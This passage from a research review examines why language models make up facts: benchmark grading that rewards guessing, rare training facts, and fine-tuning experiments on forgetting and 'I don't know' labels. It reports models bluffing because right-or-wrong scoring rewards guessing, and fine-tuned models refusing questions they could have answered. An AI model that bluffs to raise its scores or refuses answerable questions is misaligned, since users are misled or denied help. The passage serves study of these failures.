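Benchmarks that mark answers only as right or wrong don't deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice on such benchmarks. An abstention always scores 0. If at least one of a finite number of possible answers is correct, some answer must have a nonzero chance of being correct, so giving it scores more than 0 on average. Even picking one of 365 birthdays at random scores 0.27% of a point on average. The proof also covers models that search the web, because they still gain by guessing when the search finds nothing.

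To see how common this grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (fixing real software faults). The exception was WildBench, where another language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, the instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that gives the user no meaningful help, fewer than the 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors. The sample is small, but developers report results on many of these benchmarks when they release a model.

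This grading can favour the less reliable of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. Its GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. But per 100 questions it gave 4.6 more correct answers and 56 more wrong ones, so any penalty above about 0.08 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

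Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state a confidence target in each question. For example, a question could include the instruction to answer only if more than 75% confident, because an error loses 3 points and "I don't know" loses none. Some human exams have long worked this way, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues don't propose another hallucination benchmark, because developers could still get better scores on all the others by guessing.

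If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a cautious model scores higher when the penalty is high and a bold one when it is low. If the question states the penalty, a single model can do best at every setting by adjusting when it abstains. GPT-5-mini could make part of this adjustment. When instructed to always guess, it reduced its abstentions from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%.

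In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt a safeguard against hallucination. With the safeguard, the model answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed. The table gives average scores without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Errors cost 1, scoring not stated | Accuracy, scoring stated | Errors cost 1, scoring stated |
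|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score, so a developer who cared about leaderboards would have left it out. When the scoring was stated, the safeguard helped every model. The small gains in accuracy are less impressive than they look, because the procedure was different. The instructions forbade abstaining, so the model chose the better of its two answers instead. The gains with a penalty of 1 are a fairer test, but most of them also appear when the model isn't told about the penalty. Stating the penalty mainly provides a fair way to grade caution and boldness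 with the same benchmark.

Telling the models the penalty for errors was not enough to make them answer accordingly. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering. The experiment didn't train any model on the new scoring, so it cannot show that changing the benchmarks would produce chatbots that confabulate less. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold in real conversations.

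The grading argument better explains why the problem persisted than why it existed in 2022. Eight of the ten benchmarks appeared after ChatGPT. Older tests also counted only correct answers and could have influenced which models OpenAI chose to develop, but the reward used to train InstructGPT came from raters' rankings. For those first chatbots, how raters compared a confident error with an honest "I don't know" matters more.

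### Should reinforcement learning help?

The 2021 post argued that reinforcement learning should improve calibration, because a consistently overconfident or underconfident agent earns less reward than it could. But if errors are penalized no more than abstentions, as in right-or-wrong grading, a model loses no reward by being overconfident. The two arguments are consistent because they assume different rewards. The post's conclusion holds when the reward includes a suitable penalty for errors, but the post also warned that such a reward is hard to design and that a model may exploit flaws in a learned one.

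The post also identified an obstacle in RLHF itself. The penalty that keeps a model close to its SFT version does not distinguish justified changes in probability from unjustified ones. If a reply's probability rises from 1% to 50% while the other replies keep their relative proportions, the divergence is about 1.6 (using natural logarithms), whether the reply is a justified "I don't know" or a stock phrase that the reward model overrates. The author hoped for a penalty that would be small for corrections to calibration and large for other changes, but did not specify one.

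Even a well-designed reward can damage one kind of calibration. In the botanist example, a penalty of 3 makes "I don't know" the best response, because the model is only 50% sure of Vienna. With a penalty of 0.5, the threshold is one third, so the best policy is to answer "Vienna" every time. The model would then give Vienna a probability of 100% but be right only half the time, so its token probabilities would be badly calibrated. The loss of calibration that OpenAI measured in GPT-4 after reinforcement learning is therefore compatible with either a reward that encouraged bluffing or one that penalized errors sensibly.

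## Studies of training data: do models invent what they rarely read?

If models confabulate because of gaps in their pretraining text, they should make the most mistakes about facts that the text rarely mentions. To test this, researchers have to count how often a fact appears in hundreds of gigabytes of text. For *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues ran software that recognizes people, places and other entities on 2.1 terabytes of public training data. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace.

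The count of relevant documents is rough: when the researchers read 300 of the counted documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Still, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open base models, were clearly more accurate on questions with higher counts. Each prompt gave the model four questions with their answers, followed by a new question. On the TriviaQA question set, the largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when the count was about 10, and more than 55% when it was about 10,000.

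Accuracy therefore rose gradually instead of jumping after a fact's first appearance. The model that Kalai and colleagues constructed for their singleton bound retains every answer after one appearance in the training data, but BLOOM needed far more repetition. Many TriviaQA questions concern facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, so many of BLOOM's errors were probably about facts that appeared repeatedly in its training data. Even with 10,000 relevant documents, BLOOM missed nearly 45% of the questions, although the scoring accepted only exact matches to a listed answer.

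In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used a simpler measure of rarity, the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. They tested ten models on PopQA, their dataset of about 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was about 0.4 for davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, and about 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters.

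Larger models answered more questions correctly, but mostly about popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, davinci-003 scored 19%, compared with 16% for a 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo and 15% for a 6-billion-parameter one. Some of those correct answers may have been guesses, since a name often suggests a nationality, and models tended to answer "red" when asked for a colour. Kandpal and colleagues found that size helped more, but by extending BLOOM's trend, they estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents.

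### Removing documents and retraining

These correlations might arise because questions about obscure subjects are harder. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by having people answer the questions with the relevant text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data. GPT-Neo showed roughly the same pattern when the prompt included a paragraph containing the answer.

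The researchers then changed the training data. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They grouped TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents, picked 100 from each group, and deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of C4. Then they trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but differed little from the first on questions that had only a few. The first model had already done badly on those.

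Retraining tests the same questions after a change in the training text, so the difficulty of the questions cannot explain the drop. But the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues therefore looked only at questions whose documents they had removed, but this does not separate the effect of removing documents from the effect of shorter training. A comparison with questions whose documents remained would have been more convincing. The experiment also provides little evidence about facts that appear once or twice, because the first model's accuracy on them was already too low to fall much.

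### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

A wrong answer about a rare fact does not prove that the model hasn't stored it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model usually produced it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the article. They counted the model as able to recall the fact if it usually answered all four questions about it correctly, two in each direction. For example, two questions might ask where the band Oasis played its first gig, and the other two which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

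By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them directly. When models wrote out some reasoning first, they recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had otherwise failed to recall.

A model needs to pass only one of two tests to count as having stored a fact, but all four to count as recalling it. The passage may also help it guess. These problems matter less when comparing popular facts with rare ones, because the same tests apply to both. In the strongest models, the share of facts stored differed between the groups by only a few percentage points, while the share recalled often differed by more than 25. Some of the errors that Kandpal and Mallen attributed to missing knowledge may therefore have been failures of recall. However, smaller models do fail to store more facts. All of the facts tested also came from Wikipedia,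 which developers are likely to include in their training data, so the results may not apply to a birthday that appears in a single obituary.

### Setting the singleton rate

Researchers can only estimate the singleton rate of real training data. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) controlled it by building training sets of 10,000 film records and varying how often records repeated. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on these sets and had each model generate 10,000 records. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

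The direction of the result matches the theory, but the experiment does not show that the bound held. With a singleton rate of 100% and an error rate of 50%, the bound requires a miscalibration of roughly 0.5 or more. Miscalibration did rise with the singleton rate, but Miao and Kearns used the bound as a guide and did not strictly check it. Bigram models are also weak enough to join the start of one true record to the end of another, so rarity is not the only source of their errors.

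Miao and Kearns then deliberately broke the models' calibration by giving extra weight to a small, randomly chosen part of the training data. In some of the bigram models, adding weight to about 6% of the records halved the share of falsehoods, even though the singleton rate stayed the same. They repeated the test by fine-tuning larger networks on invented biographies. In one of these, T5-Small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training reduced false statements by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it.

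In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to ChatGPT, the same late repetition increased false statements. Repetition early in training reduced them, but only by 8% to 10%. Poor calibration therefore makes a lower error rate possible but does not guarantee one, which is consistent with the theory.

The reduction may also matter less for a chatbot. Miao and Kearns measured falsehoods in text that the models wrote without a prompt, so a model could score better by drawing more often on the biographies it had learned best. A chatbot's user chooses the subject, and extra training on other people's biographies will not supply facts about a person missing from the training data.

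Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, assumed that the training data make some unseen statements more plausible than others, whereas Kalai and Vempala had assumed that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If a model's plausible new statements have a 50% chance of being true, it should produce one discovery for every falsehood, compared with one for every four falsehoods if the chance is 20%.

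Researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes with given effects, then compared the proposals with results too recent to be in the training data. Training sets with more singletons (facts that appear only once) led to more correct proposals. A high singleton rate therefore seems to make a model produce more statements that are not in its training data, and how many of these are false depends on the subject.

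### Confident answers about strangers

The calibrated model in the theory spreads its probability evenly over the possible birthdays of a person who is not in its training data. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tested whether a trained network does this. They trained a network with 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six attributes, including a birth date, a university and an employer. During training, they also tested it on 16,000 invented people who never appeared in the biographies.

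The network first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace is. Its performance then stopped improving for a period that was longer when the training data covered more people. When it began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people who were not in its training data.

Zucchet and colleagues detected this overconfidence by comparing the network's loss with that of an ideal model that knows only the general statistics. For a birthday with 365 equally likely dates, the ideal model's loss is the natural log of 365, or about 5.9. A model that picks one date at random, gives it a probability of 90% and spreads the rest evenly has an average loss of about 8.2. The network's loss on strangers also rose above the ideal model's.

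The singleton bound does not predict these errors. The biographies describe the same people repeatedly, so few facts appear only once, and a calibrated model could learn all of them. The network failed on people outside its training population, and it could do well on the training data without learning to be cautious about them. A chatbot is in a similar position when a user asks about someone who is not in its training text.

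The network was still less confident about people absent from its training text than about people in it, so its probabilities contained some information about whether it had been trained on a person. However, the experiment used a very small model and artificial text. The biographies also never said that a fact was unknown, so the network's uncertainty could only appear as probability spread over several answers.

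### False answers from frequent text

In the experiments described so far, models made errors because they had too little information about a fact or failed to recall it. Models can also repeat false statements that appear often in their training data. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer incorrectly because of a misconception or superstition. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model described what a mirror is, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

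An answer counts as true if it states nothing false, so "No comment" counts. Lin and colleagues separately judged whether each answer was informative. The table gives the percentage of GPT-3's answers in each category, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Parameters | True | True and informative | True but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0 | 14.2 | 22.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 19.3 | 12.6 |
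| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 19.3 | 4.3 |
| 175 billion | 20.4 | 18.2 | 2.2 |

The largest model gave more false answers than the smallest, but also slightly more answers that were both true and informative. Truthfulness declined entirely because the largest model gave fewer true but uninformative answers. As the models grew, they gave fewer irrelevant replies and more specific falsehoods.

The choice of questions made GPT-3 look worse than it would on an ordinary sample. Lin and colleagues discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, and 437 of the final 817 questions were filtered this way. But on the 380 unfiltered questions, the largest model's average truth score was still lower than the smallest model's, at 0.28 compared with 0.38. GPT-Neo and the related GPT-J showed a similar decline as model size increased, although they were not used in the filtering.

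To check that the questions weren't just oddly phrased, Lin and colleagues turned each one into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these versions. Paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the scores. Both results suggest that the models had learned the misconceptions from human writing. Filling gaps in the training data would not fix such errors.

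Later models reversed the trend. In *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's larger web-searching models gave answers that were both true and informative more often than its smaller ones. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, but improved greatly after RLHF. OpenAI had not checked whether the RLHF data included TruthfulQA questions.

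In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (January 2025), Evans, Chua and Lin, two of whom had worked on the original test, reported that the most capable models often scored highest. They judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance. Base models also seemed to improve with size by then, but they scored well below chat-tuned models of similar general ability. Evans and colleagues took this as evidence that later training had made models more truthful. In the models trained for *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), however, accuracy on the multiple-choice version fell by an average of 25%, mostly because of supervised fine-tuning.

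Multiple-choice scores should also be read with some caution. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner reported that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. Evans and colleagues introduced a version with two choices, so random guessing would score 50%, but *judging by the cover* reports 68.9% accuracy on it from six surface features, such as the number of words and negations in an answer. Neither result proves that chatbots use these shortcuts, and Evans and colleagues found that models performed very similarly on the old and new versions.

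### Why a gap leads to an answer

Rarity helps predict which facts a model will get wrong, but Kandpal and Mallen measured only accuracy, so a model that declined to answer every obscure question would have scored no better than one that invented every answer. All four examples in Kandpal's prompts gave an answer, which encouraged the model to do the same. The biographies and film records in the controlled experiments contained no admissions of ignorance for a model to imitate. These studies can show which facts are missing or poorly learned, but not why a model guesses when it lacks a fact.

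Training can make a model less likely to make things up. *TruthRL* (2025) used reinforcement learning with different rewards for correct answers, false answers and expressions of uncertainty. On questions that almost none of the compared methods could answer correctly, the resulting model rarely made something up, while models trained in other ways often did.

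## Fine-tuning experiments: does teaching unfamiliar facts cause confabulation?

To test whether fine-tuning makes a model guess, researchers train copies of one base model on different examples and compare their answers. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts could cause false answers in two ways. The model might forget facts it had learned, or it might learn to answer questions whose answers it had never learned. Many papers call both hallucination, but only the second is the guessing that Schulman described.

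### Sorting questions by what the model knows

An experimenter first has to find out which facts the model lacks. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, using short questions generated from the database Wikidata. For each question they built ten prompts, each with four other question-answer pairs as examples. They collected one answer per prompt by greedy decoding and 16 by random sampling, for a total of 170 answers per question.

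| Category | Rule | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All ten greedy answers are correct | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Some greedy answers are correct | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | No greedy answer is correct, but at least one sampled answer is | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

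The "weakly known" category probably includes some lucky guesses, since 160 random attempts at a person's occupation may well include "journalist". The "unknown" category is more reliable, because the model later answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly, whatever the researchers trained it on. Some of these facts may still be stored in a form that the model cannot recall from a direct question, as Calderon and colleagues found for other models.

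Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of 6,142 questions with correct answers, and varied the share of unknown facts from none to all. No person, place or other entity appeared in both the training and test questions, so the model had to answer the test questions from what it had learned in pretraining.

### Slow learning and late damage

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When half the examples were unknown, its accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. This usually took 5 to 10 passes through the training set. After that, accuracy fell as the model learned the remaining unknown facts. By 50 passes it had memorized the entire set.

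The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly by models trained on a single category, and by one trained on the natural mixture of all four.

| Training examples | All questions, stopped early | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, stopped early | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
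| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

After 50 training passes over unknown facts, the model got 44% of the highly known questions wrong, although the base model had answered all of them correctly in all ten greedy attempts. Stopping training early prevented nearly all of these errors. The best training set consisted of "maybe known" facts, which improved the model's answers to similar test questions without making it worse on the highly known ones.

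A training set with more unknown facts also has fewer known ones, which could explain part of the decline. To check this, Gekhman and colleagues removed the unknown examples and trained on the rest. Removing them made almost no difference with early stopping, when the model had not yet learned the unknown facts. After 50 passes, the models trained without unknown facts did much better than those that had learned them.

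Gekhman and colleagues summarized the relationship with a linear formula. Let *K* be the number of known examples that the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and *U* the same fraction for unknown examples. The percentage of correct test answers is then approximately:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy across training sets and durations, but it is only approximate. For a model that has learned a training set of only unknown facts, it gives an accuracy of 28.6%, while the measured accuracy was 25.8%.

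Gekhman and colleagues also tested seven kinds of question that they had kept out of training, including who founded an organization and who owns it. Accuracy on these fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 points on the kinds used in training. They took the drop on the untrained kinds as evidence that the model had learned to produce answers without a basis in its knowledge, much as Schulman predicted.

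However, the experiment mostly measured forgetting. All the training examples gave an answer, so none taught the model to abstain, and Gekhman and colleagues measured only whether its answers were correct. With early stopping, the model trained on highly known facts answered 0.6% of the unknown test questions correctly, the same as the model trained on unknown facts. Removing unfamiliar facts from the training data helped the model retain what it had already learned, but there is no sign that it made the model more likely to abstain when it lacked the answer.

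### Why learning new facts damages old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) explicitly treated the loss as forgetting. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other highly known facts peaked at 93% in the first one or two passes through the training data, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they trained it only on known facts, accuracy did not fall and ended at about 96%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, ending 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts.

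Training only on known facts could still reduce a model's accuracy on other facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the model only on highly known facts, its accuracy on weakly known ones fell from about 16% to about 5%. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-7B only on "maybe known" facts, the category that worked best for Gekhman. Of 34,426 facts that the model had known well, 21% dropped to a lower category. Some of that drop is noise, because facts can change category when the same model is tested twice, but Li and colleagues attribute a significant part of the changes to fine-tuning.

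Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting. The model might have learned a habit of answering regardless of what it knows, it might have run out of room for new facts, or the new facts might have interfered with similar old ones. To compare these explanations, the researchers taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes for names, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

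The model fully learned both the facts with realistic names and those with random codes, but only the realistic names caused much forgetting. After a million new facts with realistic names, accuracy on real places was 39 points below its peak. After a million with random codes, the drop was at most 4 points. If limited capacity or a general habit of guessing had caused the forgetting, the random codes should have caused a similar drop.

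A simple model of memory shows how interference could work. Suppose the network represents each place by a list of numbers, *k*, and each possible answer by another list, *u*. It picks the answer with the highest score for that place. A small training step on a new fact changes the score of an answer *y* for an old place by:

change = η × ⟨*u*_y, *u*_new − *ū*⟩ × ⟨*k*_new, *k*_old⟩

Here η is the learning rate, *u*_new represents the new fact's answer, and *ū* is the average of the answers the model currently predicts, weighted by their probabilities. The angle brackets mean that two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the results added up, which gives a larger number for more similar lists. If the model represents "Bergadena" and Milan similarly, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, and after enough such steps "Greece" can score higher than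 "Italy".

Kaplan and colleagues tested this by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of random code. Before fine-tuning, the four kinds of name had average similarities to real cities of 0.45 (pure codes), 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71, where 1 means the representations point in the same direction. After the model learned 10,000 facts of one kind, accuracy on real places dropped by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points respectively. The theory predicts this order but not the size of the drops. Even the pure codes were moderately similar to real cities, yet they did little harm.

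Forgetting was also avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model after one pass on known facts. In further training, they added a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from the copy's, similar to the penalty OpenAI used in RLHF. The model still learned 93% of the unknown facts, and its final accuracy on the known facts was 91%, compared with 78% without the penalty.

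Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, proposed a different mechanism involving attention, the process that determines how much each earlier token influences a language model's next one. They argue that learning unfamiliar facts makes the model attend less to the name in a question and more to the words around it, so its answer fits the question but not the person named.

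The researchers tested this with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. Unlike the earlier study with invented biographies, this one distinguished between kinds of fact and kinds of task. They first trained Qwen 2.5 on biographies of 2,000 of the people, so they knew exactly which facts it had seen. For fine-tuning, they used direct questions about each attribute and reasoning tasks based on it, such as judging whether two people had studied in the same field.

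When all the training questions about one attribute concerned unfamiliar people, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for familiar people. Accuracy on the other attributes and on real Wikidata questions fell less. A small number of unfamiliar facts reduced accuracy far more when the training set had no familiar facts about the same attribute. The overall share of unfamiliar facts is therefore a poor predictor of the drop in accuracy, though some of the difference may be because the model was trained on fewer questions of that kind.

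In the reasoning tasks, the loss of accuracy spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Training on unfamiliar facts lowered accuracy on the same task by about 26%. Accuracy fell by about 17% on a version with similar words but a different meaning, and by about 7% on a version with the same meaning in different words.

The attention measurements partly support the proposed mechanism, since attention to names usually fell along with accuracy. But when Dang and colleagues added a penalty to keep the outputs of the attention layers stable, accuracy on the Wikidata questions improved while attention to names fell further. Weaker attention to names therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Kaplan's experiment with random codes also fits the mechanism poorly, because the model learned a million unfamiliar facts from questions worded just like the test questions and forgot very little.

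Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, used theory to reach a conclusion similar to Dang's. They proved that training on poorly stored facts can lead a model to ignore the subject's name and give a generic, plausible answer, even if the model has stored the right one. In experiments with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, training on lesser-known facts lowered accuracy by 5% to 10% compared with training on well-known ones.

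If a model still stores the answers, it should be possible to recover them without teaching them again. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unfamiliar facts and then on a final batch of familiar ones, which made up 20% of the data. Its accuracy rose almost to the level of a model trained only on familiar facts, although the batch included none of the test facts. Mixing in the same familiar facts from the start helped less. Much of the apparent forgetting in these experiments therefore seems to be a failure to recall facts the model still has.

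### Copying the answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model does when it never knew the answer. They reasoned that a model has trouble connecting an unfamiliar question to its answer, but can still reduce its training loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. They called such a typical answer a "blind guess" and predicted that the model would also give one to new questions it could not answer.

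In SFT, a model that can't tell which answer is right minimizes its average loss on unfamiliar training examples by giving each answer a probability equal to its share of those examples. If half of them have the answer B and half have C, a model that gives B and C a probability of 50% each has an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If it spreads its probability evenly over A, B, C and D, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39.

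Kang and colleagues built this training set from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on it. The correct answers to the familiar examples were spread evenly over all four letters, while those to the unfamiliar examples were always B or C. On familiar test questions, the model favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, its probabilities for B and C each approached 50%, even when the correct answer was A or D. A model trained with evenly spread letters approached 25% for each.

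They then used TriviaQA, where answers are short phrases instead of letters. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, they sampled 12 answers from the base model and counted the wrong ones. They compared three ways of labelling the same training questions:

| Labels in the training data | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
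| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the correct answer for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, picked at random | "I don't know" about equally often at every level of familiarity |

The random labels control for the possibility that the model had only learned that "I don't know" was a common phrase. If it had, the second and third models would have behaved alike. Instead, the second abstained mainly when it lacked the answer, so the base model must already contain some usable signal of which questions it can answer, and SFT connected that signal to a response.

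Kang and colleagues' experiment tests the behaviour-cloning argument more directly than Gekhman's, because the argument is about what a model writes when it lacks the demonstrator's knowledge. Kang and colleagues kept the questions and the base model the same, changed only what the demonstrator wrote, and looked at the model's responses to questions it could not answer. Gekhman and colleagues changed which facts the model studied and measured how many old facts it got right. A model that forgot nothing could pass their test even if it made up an answer to every question about an unfamiliar person.

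Kang's result also changes what Schulman's warning means in practice. Unfamiliar questions in the training data do not have to cause confabulation, because the same question can train a model to guess or to abstain, depending on the response paired with it.

Reinforcement learning produced a similar contrast. Both versions of the reward gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. In one version, "I don't know" also scored −3, so a guess could never score worse than abstaining, and the model guessed more as questions became less familiar. In the other, "I don't know" scored 0, so answering raised the expected score only if the model was more than 60% likely to be right, and the model abstained more as questions became less familiar.

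The study took its test questions from the same source as its training questions, so it does not show whether a model that learns to abstain on trivia will also abstain on other subjects, such as medicine. The main experiments used one model, although the 2025 version of the paper adds supporting results for Mistral 7B.

### Relabelling as a remedy, and what it costs

Zhang, Diao and colleagues had already proposed teaching a model to refuse by using facts it lacks, in *R-Tuning* (2023). Gekhman and colleagues tried a simple form of this on the training set in which half the facts were unknown. They replaced the answers to questions about the unknown facts with "I don't know". The table shows the results per 100 test questions, calculated from the percentages they report.

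| Labels for unknown training facts | Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Stopped early | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| Correct answers | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

With early stopping, relabelling removed about 35 wrong answers per 100 questions but also lost about 7 correct ones. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, consistent with the improvement Zhang and colleagues found. After relabelling, longer training did little harm, probably because the model no longer had to memorize thousands of unfamiliar facts.

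Some of the refusals were needless. The model declined to answer 41% of the test questions, but only 33% were in the "unknown" category. Even if it declined every unknown question, at least 8 of every 41 refusals were on questions the base model could sometimes answer correctly. OpenAI described this drawback of caution in 2022. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, the relabelled model still scores higher whenever a wrong answer loses more than about 0.2 points.

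The model was still wrong on 38% of the questions it answered. The labels treat every fact as known or unknown, but many test questions fell in between. The model was trained to answer "maybe known" and "weakly known" questions rather than decline them.

Relabelling is harder for long answers. A model may have learned a politician's office but not her date of birth, and "I don't know" would leave out the office too. Kang and colleagues point out that a suitable example answer would include only the details familiar to the model, and that such an answer is difficult for a person to write. For biographies and plot summaries, they instead used reinforcement learning with a reward model trained to avoid overrating unfamiliar claims.

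### From trivia questions to ChatGPT's training data

The training sets in these experiments differ greatly from ChatGPT's. Gekhman's contained only short factual questions, whereas OpenAI's contractors wrote whole conversations. The worst damage in Gekhman's experiments appeared after the model had memorized thousands of facts it had lacked. Outside researchers can't tell how many of the contractors' answers contained facts that ChatGPT's model lacked, or how many of those facts it learned. Gekhman and colleagues also tested only one model, and they left out other tasks because these might have introduced new facts that they couldn't control.

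Kaplan and colleagues came closer to ordinary chatbot training by fine-tuning the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from the dataset behind Alpaca, the model Schulman had cited as a warning. Accuracy on facts the model knew well rose from 82% to 87% after three passes through the data, then fell to 80% after five. The test had only 229 questions, so the final score was about 17 correct answers below the peak and about 6 below the starting point. Forgetting seems to occur with realistic data, but the net loss here was small. The test did not measure whether the model became more willing to answer questions about things it had never known.

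Forgetting is therefore a weak explanation for ChatGPT's made-up claims. It could account for some errors about facts the base model had learned, but not for invented details about people who rarely appeared in its pretraining data. Kang's explanation covers those cases and assumes much less about the fine-tuning data. It requires only that the contractors answered questions unfamiliar to the model as confidently as familiar ones.

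Fine-tuning could also explain why ChatGPT sometimes said it didn't know something and then answered correctly when the question was slightly reworded. If contractors wrote "I don't know" whenever they didn't know the answer themselves, those labels would resemble the random ones in Kang's third training set, which taught the model to abstain but not when to do so. This is an inference from small models, and ChatGPT also went through RLHF, which could have made it abstain more or less often.

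Some developers have acted on the findings anyway. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta fine-tuned its Llama 3 models on examples chosen to match what the models had learned in pretraining.

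## Measurements of confidence before and after human-feedback training

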